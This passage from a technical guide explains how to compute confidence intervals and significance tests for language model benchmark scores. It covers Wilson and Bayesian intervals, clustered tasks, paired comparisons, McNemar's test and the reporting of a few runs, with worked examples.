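- It failed for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. The widened interval covered the true value 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The estimates of ρ for this score varied between 0.00 and 0.61 depending on which questions were in the pilot.
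- It corrects the width of an interval but not its position. Drawing repositories with equal probability made the average score on SWE-bench Verified 3 to 4 pp too low, because large repositories then counted for less than their share of the tasks.

The formula can fit well even when shared sources do not cause the extra variance. Qiu showed this by grouping the problems in MATH-500, which has no templates, by subject and difficulty and drawing whole groups. The design effect predicted the increase in the standard deviation fairly well (3.1 times, against a measured 2.9). But the increase came from the changing mix of subjects and levels, and it disappeared when every draw had the same mix. Evaluators should fix the mix before estimating ρ. A changing mix of task difficulty may also explain much of the repository effect on SWE-bench Verified, where the median ρ fell from 0.034 to 0.012 after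 Qiu accounted for difficulty.

### Scores near 0 or 100%

The Wald interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails near 0 or 100% because it estimates the spread from p, the observed score over n attempts. If a model succeeds on three attempts out of three, p is 1, p(1 − p) is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. But a model with an 80% chance of success on each attempt would also succeed on all three about half the time.

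Like the Wald interval, the percentile bootstrap interval shrinks to a point when every observation is a success, because every resample then contains only successes. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) reports a simulation of classification tasks in which, with a true score of 95% and ten observations, the Wald interval's coverage was 40% and the bootstrap's was 38%. All ten observations are successes 60% of the time, and both intervals then miss the true score.

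The Wilson interval, published in 1927, avoids this by computing the spread from each candidate for the true probability instead of from the observed score. It includes every probability that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of p. Solving for the two ends gives

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For three successes in three attempts, z²/(2n) is 0.640. The centre is 1.640/2.281 = 0.719 and the half-width is 0.640/2.281 = 0.281, so the interval runs from 44% to 100%.

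Other methods make a similar adjustment. The Agresti–Coull interval adds two imaginary successes and two failures to the data before applying the Wald formula. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage, so it is usually wider than necessary. Anglin proposes adding one success and one failure before bootstrap resampling. The Bayesian interval in the table's last row starts with all success probabilities equally plausible. The table compares these methods on three successes in three attempts and on a safety test in which a model answers none of 50 independent harmful requests.

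| Method | 3 successes in 3 attempts | 0 harmful answers in 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 100% to 100% | 0% to 0% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 100% to 100% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 44% to 100% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Agresti–Coull | 38% to 105% | −1.3% to 8.7% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 29% to 100% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Bootstrap with one added success and one added failure | 40% to 100% | 0% to 5.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 40% to 99% | 0.05% to 7.0% |

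Fifty refusals in a row are thus compatible with a model that complies with one harmful request in 15. The methods disagree more about three successes in three attempts, because their assumptions matter more with so little data. Wilson's lower end of 44% is somewhat optimistic, since a model with a 40% success probability succeeds in all three attempts 6% of the time, and the interval then excludes the true probability. Wilson's coverage is close to 95% on average over different success probabilities, though it can be lower for particular ones.

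D'Oro and colleagues compared Wald and Wilson intervals on single configurations of their phone tasks, where a model always failed on about 68% of configurations and always succeeded on the other 32%. They simulated attempts with success probabilities based on those results. With three attempts per configuration, the Wald interval covered the true probability only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval's coverage was near 95% for every number of attempts they tried, including one. The Wald interval has zero width when all three attempts have the same result, but with mixed results, such as two successes in three, it is so wide that it almost always contains the true value. The 25% is therefore roughly the share of configurations with mixed results.

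The exact figure depends on the simulation. It gave every configuration a success probability strictly between 0 and 1, so an interval of zero width could never be right. If some tasks are impossible for a model, an interval of 0% to 0% is correct for them, and the Wald interval is right more than 25% of the time. But three failures aren't enough to tell an impossible task from a difficult one, so the wider interval is still the one to report.

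### Benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks

A small benchmark can produce poor intervals even when its score is not extreme. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 independent tasks and true scores spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 tasks, the 95% Wald interval covered the true score 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should. Percentile bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage at every benchmark size.

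Bowyer and colleagues also found these problems in real results. On a 20-question test of tool use and the 15 questions of a 2025 AIME contest, some Wald intervals extended beyond 0 or 100% and others had zero width. They deliberately don't give a number of tasks above which the Wald formula is safe, because that depends on the data. Switching to Wilson intervals has little downside in any case, because on a large benchmark they are almost the same as Wald intervals. For the new model in the running example, which solved 310 of 500 tasks, Wilson gives 57.7% to 66.1% and Wald gives 57.7% to 66.3%.

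The simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian intervals because it drew the true scores from a uniform distribution, which was also the Bayesian prior. When the two match, a Bayesian interval has exactly its stated coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried models that were mostly strong or mostly weak while keeping the uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals' coverage was still generally no worse than the Wald interval's, and often better.

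Wilson's formula assumes independent tasks, so it fails when tasks come in groups. In another simulation with related questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at all sizes. The clustered standard errors that Miller recommends for questions about a shared passage were too small when there were few questions.

### Groups of tasks in small samples

Anglin examined corrections for small samples and grouped data together. In this setting, a language model sorts texts, such as statements by therapists, into categories. Each person contributes several texts, so people correspond to sources and texts to tasks. In the simulation, the model's accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people. Each sample contained 5 to 50 people, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts per person.

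With 30 texts per person, an Agresti–Coull interval that treated the texts as independent had only about 65% coverage. The cluster bootstrap's coverage stayed below 90% with fewer than 20 people. Adding one imaginary person with one success and one failure brought that coverage to 92% with 20 people. The hierarchical bootstrap had 95% coverage with the same addition.

The double counting described in the previous section explains why this result seems to contradict the advice there to use the cluster bootstrap by default. With 30 texts per person, resampling the texts makes the interval about 10% wider than the true variation justifies. This roughly makes up for the cluster bootstrap's interval being too narrow with 20 people. With three texts per person, the excess is about 22%, which is more than the interval needs. In that case, Anglin found that the hierarchical bootstrap's coverage was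 consistently above 95%, while the cluster bootstrap with the imaginary person stayed close to 95%.

Anglin therefore recommends the hierarchical bootstrap when each group contains many observations and the cluster bootstrap when each contains about three. A benchmark with three runs per task would therefore use the cluster bootstrap. But the simulation used only one average accuracy and one correlation within people, and the two errors that cancel out there may not cancel in other settings.

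The Wilson or Agresti–Coull formula did as well as the best bootstrap when used with an adjusted sample size. The evaluator divides the number of tasks by the design effect to get the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. The evaluator then multiplies this by (1.96/t)², where t is the multiplier from the t-distribution for the number of sources, and puts the result into the formula.

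In the running example, suppose again that the 500 tasks come from ten repositories and that differences between repositories make up 0.03 of the total variance of 0.24. Then ρ is 0.125, the design effect is 7.1 and the effective sample size is 70. With ten repositories, t is 2.26, and adjusting for it lowers the effective sample size to 53. Wilson's interval for the new model's 62% is then 48% to 74%, about three times as wide as the simple interval. With 20 people and 30 texts each, the adjusted Agresti–Coull interval covered the true value 94.7% of the time, compared with 93.0% without the t-distribution.

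The formula assumes that the correlation is the same within every source and that sources are of roughly equal size. It also works only for scores that are simple proportions. For other scores, such as F1, which combines two kinds of classification error, Anglin recommends a bootstrap with imaginary observations. When the true score was 95% and the sample was small, adding two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures, instead of one of each, pulled the interval too far towards 50%.

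### Hierarchical Bayesian models

The alternative to resampling is to write down a model of how the results arise and estimate all its parts together. For a benchmark with sources, a simple version is

logit(p) = μ + source effect + task effect

where p is the success probability on a task and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The logit converts a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit, so an interval can't extend beyond 0 or 100%. The parameter μ is the language model's general level of ability. The source effects come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_source, and the task effects from one with standard deviation σ_task. A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior distribution for μ and the two standard deviations. Combining the priors with the results gives a posterior distribution, which contains the probability of each possible value after seeing the data.

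Bowyer and colleagues recommend using the posterior to compute the probability that one model is better than another. In the running example, the new model has a 74% probability of being better than the baseline, assuming uniform priors and independent answers.

The shared distribution of source effects produces partial pooling, which estimates a model's score on each source as a weighted average of its score there and its overall score. The source's own score gets more weight when the source has many tasks or when sources differ a lot. Suppose a model scores 60% overall and solves four of five tasks (80%) from one repository. With the variances used above (0.03 between repositories and 0.21 within them), the weight on the repository's own score is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.21/5) = 0.42, and the estimate is about 68%. If the model had solved 40 of 50 tasks, the weight would be 0.88 and the estimate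 78%.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) developed this approach into a software package, *HiBayES*, at the UK AI Security Institute. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 47% of 1,257 coding tasks and 84% of 6,768 reasoning tasks. The plain average is about 78%, mainly because there are more reasoning tasks. Their model places the overall score midway between the two domains, with an interval that spans both. They present the plain average as an overestimate, but it describes this collection of tasks, while the midpoint gives coding and reasoning equal weight. Evaluators have to choose between the two before doing any statistics.

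Their rule that two language models perform equally well if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's also needs caution. For example, a model that solves 12 of 20 tasks has an interval from 39% to 78%, and one that solves 350 of 500 has an interval from 66% to 74%. The second interval lies inside the first, but the scores are 10 points apart, and 20 tasks are far too few to show that the models are equal.

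The choice of distribution matters as much as the choice of levels. On GAIA, Luettgau and colleagues gave several models ten attempts per task, and most tasks had a success rate of either 0 or 100%. A binomial model, which assumes that tasks with the same predicted probability have the same success probability, fitted these results poorly. A beta-binomial model fitted better. It draws a separate success probability for each combination of language model, task and setting from a beta distribution around the predicted value. A concentration parameter controls the spread, and the correlation between two attempts is 1/(1 + concentration). The correlation of 0.75 in the running example corresponds to a concentration of one third, which puts most success probabilities near 0 or 1.

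Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, reached the same conclusion on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, an agent benchmark. They started from the Rasch model of educational testing, in which the logit of the success probability is the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty, and added a concentration parameter. The new model fit both benchmarks much better. The ranking of agents hardly changed (correlation at least 0.995), but the standard approaches had substantially underestimated the uncertainty. If runs are independent, the extra variation, which a beta-binomial model allows for but doesn't explain, must come from agents that are better or worse at particular tasks than their general ability predicts.

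*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compared simple intervals, a bootstrap of single tasks, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models on question-answering benchmarks and an agent benchmark. The results favoured the Bayesian models. Methods that ignored the structure of the data gave biased estimates, which could make differences between models look significant when they were not. On the agent benchmark, the cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted considerably with the amount of data, while the Bayesian estimates of how much additional reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to it. Stable estimates are useful when each attempt is expensive, but they can still be inaccurate, since a strong prior keeps estimates stable even if it is wrong.

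The prior matters most when there are few sources. If the running example's 500 tasks came from only two repositories, the data would contain almost no information about σ_source, and the width of the interval would depend mainly on the analyst's prior for it. The 95% interval for one score would be about ±8 pp if the standard deviation between repositories were 5 pp, ±13 pp if it were 9 pp (roughly what Qiu's correlation for SWE-bench Verified implies), and ±24 pp if it were 17 pp.

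Luettgau and colleagues use a prior under which the standard deviation between domains is very probably below 0.2 on the logit scale, or about 5 pp for a score near 60%. They describe their priors as mildly informative, but the coding and reasoning scores in their example are 1.8 apart on that scale. The example had thousands of tasks, which outweighed the prior, but twenty tasks per domain might not. They respond to the objection that priors are subjective by noting that a stated prior can be criticized, and they recommend simulating data from it before the analysis to see whether the results look plausible. Bowyer and colleagues prefer uniform priors for the score itself, so that the benchmark results determine the interval. With two sources, however, no prior for σ_source is neutral. The most defensible choice is probably a prior based on earlier evaluations of the same benchmark, which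 Qiu also uses to widen the ordinary interval.

Bayesian models also take more work than a formula. The software estimates the posterior by drawing thousands of random samples, and the analyst has to check that separate sequences of samples agree. But the analyst can use one fitted model for both the fixed-benchmark and the population question, by either keeping the estimated task and source effects or drawing new ones. The fitted model also shows where the variation comes from. Keller and colleagues use related models to divide the variance into its parts and to estimate the difficulty of each task, which can help developers find tasks that are too easy or too hard to distinguish between language models.

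## Comparing two models on the same tasks

Both models attempted the same 500 tasks, but the interval of 2 ± 6 pp from the first section was calculated as if each had attempted a separate set of 500. An unusually hard selection of tasks would have lowered both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of that shared effect. A paired comparison accounts for this by using the difference between the two models' scores on each task.

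### Why models fail on the same tasks

Some tasks are hard for almost any model because they need many steps or are ambiguous. Models also make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to MMLU's four-option questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure, 87%, for 15 models on legal questions.

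These figures describe which wrong answer the models chose, but a paired comparison depends on how often both models fail the same task. That rate varies between benchmarks. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 17 models in one test failed the same 5.2% of MATH-500 problems, while each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models that attempted them.

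Pairing helps whenever the tasks that are easier for one model also tend to be easier for the other, even if no task defeats every model. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured this on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. Among the top ten open-weight models on an older leaderboard, the correlation between the results of models ranked next to each other ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. It was highest between variants of one model and lowest between models from different developers.

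### The variance of a paired difference

The five tasks in the first section's invented table show how subtraction works. Each model attempted each task three times:

| Task | New model | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/3 | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | +1/3 |
| 3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The new model's results range from 0 to 100%, with a standard deviation of 43 pp. The differences between the two models have a standard deviation of only 18 pp, because task 3 is hard for both and task 4 is easy for both.

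Let σ²_diff be the variance, across tasks, of the true difference between the two models' success probabilities. Each observed difference also contains luck from both models' runs, which adds σ²_run/R twice if the models have the same run variance. The variance of the average difference over N independent tasks is therefore

(σ²_diff + 2σ²_run/R) / N

The standard deviation of the N observed differences already includes both parts, so an evaluator can get this interval without estimating them separately. Dividing that standard deviation by √N gives the standard error.

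If both models have a task variance of σ²_task and their success probabilities have correlation ρ, then σ²_diff = 2σ²_task(1 − ρ). In the running example, if ρ is 0.9, σ²_diff is 2 × 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.036. The correlation between the models' results in a single run is lower, about 0.68, because chance affects each run independently. That 0.68 is within the range that Kotawala measured.

Miller's 2024 paper is the source of the formulas that evaluators now commonly use for this. If a paper gives only each model's standard error and the correlation between their results, the paired standard error is

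√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

When the two standard errors are equal, a correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the variance. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, which doesn't match the formula. For related tasks, such as several questions about one passage, Miller adds the products of the differences within each group to the variance. This widens the interval when one model does consistently better on some groups.

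Miller recommends that technical reports give the difference, its standard error and the correlation for each pair of models. An invented comparison in the paper shows why. A model called Dreadnought beats another called Galleon on two benchmarks out of three, but the only statistically significant lead is Galleon's, which is the smallest. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics problems, with a paired interval from 1.2 to 3.8 points. Dreadnought leads by about 3 points on each of the other two benchmarks, which have 164 programming problems and 250 mathematics problems in each of ten languages, and both intervals include zero.

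### Three intervals for one gain

With three runs per model, the running example's gain of 2 pp can have three different intervals:

| Analysis | Variance | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, population question | 2 × (0.18 + 0.02)/500 | 2.83 pp | 2 ± 5.5 pp |
| Paired, population question | (0.036 + 0.04)/500 | 1.23 pp | 2 ± 2.4 pp |
| Fixed-benchmark question | 0.04/500 | 0.89 pp | 2 ± 1.75 pp |

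The gain is significant only for the fixed-benchmark question. The three results are consistent because each is correct for its own question or assumptions.

The unpaired interval is right if each model attempted a separate random selection of 500 tasks. It is also the best a reader can do with two published scores and no task-level results. When both models attempted the same tasks, it is too wide. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) uses it anyway for some comparisons, on the grounds that a wider interval is more cautious. That is true for a claim that one model is better, but not for a claim that two models are about equal or that a new version is no less safe than the old one, because a wide interval can hide a real difference.

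The paired interval, from −0.4 to +4.4 pp, is the relevant one for a company that wants to know which model is better at tasks of this kind. The new model's advantage varies from task to task, with a standard deviation of 19 pp, so the baseline could score higher on another set of 500 tasks.

The fixed-benchmark interval runs from 0.25 to 3.75 pp. It leaves out σ²_diff because the 500 tasks don't change. The interval is entirely above zero, so the safety team could already conclude that the new model does better on its fixed list of 500 requests.

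Pairing narrows the interval less when the models are unrelated. Kotawala measured a correlation of 0.48 between the single-run results of Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2 on MMLU-Pro. In the running example, that correlation would raise σ²_diff to about 0.13 and widen the paired interval to ±3.6 pp.

Pairing removes much of the task variance, so run variance makes up a larger share of what remains. In the running example, using three runs instead of one reduces the standard error of a single score by 9%, but reduces that of the paired difference by 30%.

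### The paired hierarchical bootstrap

The bootstrap can also preserve the pairing. For two models with R runs each, it works as follows:

1. Draw N tasks with replacement, and use the same draw for both models.
2. For each drawn task, draw R of the new model's runs with replacement. Separately, draw R of the baseline's runs.
3. Compute both scores and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

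If the tasks come from a sample of sources, the procedure first draws sources, again once for both models. The draw must be shared because separate draws could give one model an easy selection and the other a hard one, and the bootstrap would then produce the unpaired interval. Runs need separate draws for each model because run 1 of the new model normally has no connection with run 1 of the baseline.

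Step 2 counts the run variance twice. This widened the interval for a single score by only 3%, but it widens the interval for the difference between two models by 16%, from ±2.4 to ±2.8 pp. With three runs, the double counting adds 0.013 to the variance for each model, or 0.027 in total. That is a large addition because pairing cancels most of the variation in task difficulty, leaving a variance of only 0.076. With the wider interval, a gain of 2.6 pp would wrongly appear non-significant.

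The remedy is again to leave out step 2 and keep all of a task's runs together for both models. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks for agents that can also use a graphical interface, does this. It gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol three attempts at each of 29 game-programming tasks and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. GPT-6 Astra solved 18 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol nine, a gap of 31.0 pp with a 95% interval of 13.8–48.3 pp. Because the 29 tasks come from only 12 games, the paper also resampled whole games, which widened the interval slightly, to 11.5–50.0 pp.

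Keeping the attempts together also helps with this kind of score because resampling them would lower both models' scores as well as add noise. If a model solved a task on one attempt out of three, three attempts drawn with replacement from those would miss the success 30% of the time.

The order in which the bootstrap resamples the levels also matters. *GraSP* (2026), which tests a method for combining an agent's skills, also uses a "paired hierarchical bootstrap", but it draws three runs first and then draws a new sample of tasks within each run. This treats three attempts at one task as attempts at three different tasks, so it divides the contribution of σ²_diff by three. The method also counts the run variance twice, which happens to offset this error with the running example's numbers. With the σ²_diff of 0.13 for unrelated models, the interval would be about 20% too narrow.

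### Judging a gap by overlapping intervals

As the first section showed, two scores can differ significantly when their error bars overlap, even if the scores are independent. Many readers nevertheless take overlapping bars to mean that the difference is not significant. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes informal polls in which scientists saw graphs of two methods whose error bars overlapped although the difference was significant. A large majority judged the methods equivalent because of the overlap.

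Concluding from overlapping intervals that a difference is not significant is a much worse mistake when the comparison is paired. In the running example with three runs, each score has an interval of ±3.9 pp, so the two intervals overlap until the gap reaches 7.8 pp. The paired difference, however, is significant from 2.4 pp. Suppose the new model had scored 65% instead of 62%, with the same variances. Its interval would run from 61.1% to 68.9% and the baseline's interval from 56.1% to 63.9%, so they would overlap by almost 3 pp. The paired interval for the gain would be 5 ± 2.4 pp, with a p-value of about 0.00005.

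If two 95% intervals computed in this way don't overlap, the difference is significant, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two standard errors.

Some researchers draw narrower intervals so that overlap works as a test. *Contrasting Diversity Values* reports simulations in which overlap between 84% intervals came closest to a test at the 5% level for independent samples. The 84% level doesn't apply to models tested on the same tasks. In the running example the right level would be about 45%, and it would change with every pair of models, so it is simpler to report the interval for the difference.

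### McNemar's test

When each model has attempted each task once, every task falls into one of four groups. For the running example with one run per model, a typical result would be:

| | Baseline solved it | Baseline failed |
|---|---|---|
| New model solved it | 266 | 44 |
| New model failed | 34 | 156 |

The 422 tasks on which the models had the same result give no evidence about which is better. In 1947 the psychologist Quinn McNemar proposed a test that uses only the discordant tasks, which here are the other 78. If the models were equally good, each discordant task would be as likely to favour one as the other. The exact version of the test calculates how often 78 such tasks would split at least as unevenly as 44 to 34, which is about 31% of the time, so p = 0.31. The unpaired calculation in the first section gave p = 0.52 for the same scores.

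With 78 discordant tasks, the difference is significant at the 5% level under the exact test if the split is at least 49 to 29. That is a lead of 20 tasks, or 4 percentage points, compared with 30 tasks for the unpaired test.

The exact version matters most when there are few discordant tasks. Suppose the models differ on only four tasks out of 500, and all four favour the new model. Four tosses of a fair coin land on the same side one time in eight, so p = 0.125. But the gain would be significant under a paired bootstrap, because about 98% of replicates contain at least one of the four tasks and none contains a task that favours the baseline. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of how variations in communication affect email agents, uses the exact test for this reason. On one of its datasets, 20 of 114 comparisons had fewer than ten discordant items.

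This protection makes the exact version slightly less likely to detect a real difference. Kotawala simulated 500 questions with true differences that the tests should have detected about 80% of the time. The paired bootstrap and the approximate version of McNemar's test typically detected 79%, and the exact version 76%. The two versions can also disagree in borderline cases. On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most plausible ending for a text, the older models Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B gave discordant results on 544 questions, split 295 to 249. The approximate version gives p = 0.049 and the exact one 0.054. With either version, the evidence for a gap of 0.46 pp is weak.

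McNemar's test assumes the pairs are independent, so pooling pairs from several runs is as wrong here as for a single score. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, counts each word or word piece as a separate pair in one of its tests. Words from the same sentence may have correlated difficulty, so the p-values could be too small.

### Permutation tests and their history in language processing

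A permutation test, also called a randomization test, applies the same idea to any score and any number of runs. If two models are equally good, exchanging their results on a task should make no difference. The analyst therefore swaps the two models' results on each task with a probability of one half, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the gap is at least as large as the observed gap. With one right-or-wrong result per model and task, this is the same as McNemar's exact test.

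A permutation test answers different questions depending on which results the analyst shuffles. In the running example with three runs, swapping the two models' results for whole tasks gives a p-value of about 0.11, in line with the paired interval for the population question. Randomly reassigning the six attempts at each task, three to each model, instead tests whether the two models have the same success probability on every one of the 500 tasks, and gives a p-value of about 0.04. If the tasks come from a sample of sources, the analyst should swap whole sources. With five sources, there are only 32 ways to do this, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.06 and no gain could be significant at the 5% level.

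*What is a randomization test?* (2022) traces randomization tests to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1935. By 1993, they were in use at the Message Understanding Conferences, which compared systems for extracting information from text. In 2000, Alexander Yeh's *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* showed that common tests often missed real differences because they treated two systems' results on the same texts as independent. Yeh recommended randomization tests, partly because they work for scores such as F1, and used 1,048,576 shuffles for larger test sets.

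Machine translation researchers adopted the paired bootstrap instead. The field's standard score, BLEU, compares a system's translations with human ones over the whole test set, so it isn't an average over sentences and there is no simple formula for its error. In *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* (2004), Philipp Koehn drew new test sets from the original sentences, scored both systems on each, and counted how often one system won. He reported that even 300 sentences could be enough to confirm a difference.

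Researchers often hoped for a rule of thumb, such as a gain of one point always being significant. Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein tested this idea in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP* (2012) and found that the gain needed for significance depended on the size of the test set and on how similar the two systems were. Similar systems needed a smaller gain, which agrees with the variance formula, since their σ²_diff is smaller.

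In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (2018), Dror, Baumer and colleagues reviewed papers from two leading venues in 2017 and found that they often left out significance tests or used the wrong one. Their guide matches tests to types of score and recommends McNemar's test for paired right-or-wrong results. Methods for comparing two models on the same tasks were therefore well established before today's language models, and Miller adapted them to benchmarks with repeated runs and grouped questions.

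### How many leaderboard gaps remain

Kotawala applied paired tests to the nine gaps between adjacent models in the MMLU-Pro top ten. The study calls a gap "resolved" if the benchmark is large enough to detect a true gap of that size 80% of the time. This requires an observed gap of at least 2.8 standard errors, whereas significance requires only 1.96. Four of the nine gaps were unresolved. Three of these were also not significant, but the fourth, a gap of 0.86 pp, was significant (p = 0.008).

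These results treat the 12,032 questions as independent, but the questions come from 14 subjects, such as law and physics, and one model may be better than another mainly in some subjects. When Kotawala grouped the questions by subject, the number of unresolved gaps rose to six. The fourth and fifth models, for example, were 6.6 pp apart. Their per-question score differences had a within-subject correlation of only 0.036, but with about 860 questions per subject, the design effect was 31.5. This widened the paired interval from about ±0.9 to ±4.9 pp, so the gap was still significant but no longer resolved. For the fifth and sixth models, which were 1.9 pp apart, the same correction raised the p-value from 0.00006 to about 0.12.

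Six is the right count only if the claim covers a wider range of knowledge than these 14 subjects. The count also depends on the grouping. It was five when Kotawala split each subject in half, and nine with four groups based on difficulty. The difficulty groups are the least convincing, because Kotawala formed them from the same ten models' results and they don't correspond to any source of questions.

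Grouping related tasks doesn't always make much difference. The 84 game-programming tasks in *OpenGameEval* (2026) share 11 starting files, but tasks from the same file were no more alike than others, and grouping them by file raised the standard errors by only 6% on average. The small number of tasks was a greater limitation. Even with 16 attempts per task and a paired analysis, the median pair of models would have to differ by 9.2 percentage points for an 80% chance of a significant result.

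Kotawala also found that an unpaired test needs more questions than a paired one to detect the same gap, with a median of 2.15 times as many across 40 comparisons between five small open-weight models. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's formula for the number of questions assumes a paired analysis and subtracts the covariance between the models. Evaluators who follow Miller's advice therefore already benefit from pairing.

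Zhou and colleagues also used the paired hierarchical bootstrap, with one draw of problems for all models, when they found 12 of the 15 gaps in their LeetCode ranking "unresolved". In their paper, the word simply means not significant at the 95% level. The three significant gaps were:

| Higher-scoring model | Lower-scoring model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (81.2%) | QwQ-Plus (72.9%) | 8.3 pp |
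| DeepSeek-V3.2 (48.7%) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (41.6%) | 7.1 pp |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (41.6%) | Qwen-Turbo (34.7%) | 6.9 pp |

The other 12 gaps included one of 5.5 percentage points between Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus. The bootstrap's double counting explains little of this, since keeping each problem's runs together gave three or four significant gaps, depending on the random seed. With 99 problems, even a paired comparison can detect only large differences between neighbouring models.

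The ranking is still informative for models that are further apart. The top four models finished ahead of all the others in nearly every replicate, although their order was uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored highest, came first in 57% of replicates, o4-mini in 35% and DeepSeek-R1 in 11%, with ties counting for both models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model whose 95% interval contained a single rank, the 14th.

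## What an average of a few runs can show

Papers that repeat their evaluations often run each model three times and report the mean with a ± value, such as "62.0 ± 1.1". The mean is a better estimate than any single score. The ± value is harder to use, because papers use the sign for different quantities and three runs give very little information about spread.

In the running example, suppose the new model solved 305, 309 and 316 of the 500 tasks in its three runs (61.0%, 61.8% and 63.2%), and the baseline solved 294, 302 and 304 (58.8%, 60.4% and 60.8%). The means are 62% and 60%.

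### Standard deviation and standard error

The standard deviation measures how much single runs vary. The new model's scores lie 1.0 pp below, 0.2 pp below and 1.2 pp above their mean. Adding the squares of these distances, dividing by R − 1 = 2 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.1 pp. The standard error measures the uncertainty in the mean of the three runs. It equals the standard deviation divided by √3, or 0.64 pp. With more runs, the standard error keeps shrinking, while the standard deviation settles near its true value. So "62.0 ± 1.1" and "62.0 ± 0.6" can describe the same three runs, and reporting the standard error instead of the standard deviation makes the error bars 42% smaller without any new data.

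Neither is a 95% interval. The table shows how often four common ranges contain the true mean. The true mean here is the average the model would reach over unlimited runs on these 500 tasks. These frequencies assume that run scores are normally distributed.

| What the ± shows | New model's score | How often the range contains the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 62.0 ± 0.6 | 58% |
| Standard deviation | 62.0 ± 1.1 | 77% |
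| 1.96 standard errors | 62.0 ± 1.3 | 81% |
| 4.30 standard errors | 62.0 ± 2.8 | 95% |

The multiplier of 4.30 is the t-distribution's value for three scores. It falls to 2.78 with five runs and 2.26 with ten.

Three runs give a very imprecise estimate of spread. A 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. For the new model, that interval is 0.6 to 7.0 pp.

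Three runs per method are usually too few to show that one method is more consistent than another. In *How Much, Then Where*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare FACTOR, their reinforcement learning method for training agents, with an existing method called SERL, training a model three times with each. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulator, FACTOR scored 92.0% ± 0.5 and SERL 89.8% ± 1.1, where ± is the standard deviation. They point out that FACTOR had the lower standard deviation on all three of their benchmarks. But with three scores each, one standard deviation has to be more than six times the other for the difference to be significant. If the two methods were equally consistent, a ratio as large as the one on ALFWorld would still occur about a third of the time.

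### Bootstrapping three scores

A bootstrap doesn't solve the problem, because with three runs its 95% percentile interval always runs from the lowest score to the highest. Each replicate draws three scores with replacement, which can happen in 27 equally likely ways. One of those ways draws the lowest score all three times, so it occurs 3.7% of the time, more than the 2.5% that the percentile method cuts off at each end. The same is true of the highest score. For the new model, the interval is 61.0% to 63.2%, however many replicates the researcher computes.

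If runs are independent and each is equally likely to land above or below the true mean, all three runs land on the same side in a quarter of studies. In those studies, the interval from the lowest to the highest run misses the true mean, so its coverage is 75%.

The same flaw can make noise look like a significant gain. Suppose researchers train a model three times with a new method and three times with the old one, then bootstrap the three differences. The interval excludes zero exactly when all three differences have the same sign. If the methods are equally good, that happens 25% of the time instead of 5%.

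When all the differences between two models' scores share a sign, a sign test calculates how often that would happen if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. The two-sided p-value is 0.25 for three differences, 0.06 for five and 0.03 for six, so the test needs at least six to reach the 5% level. The bootstrap also needs at least six to keep false positives to 5%, because its interval never extends beyond the observed differences and so excludes zero whenever they all share a sign.

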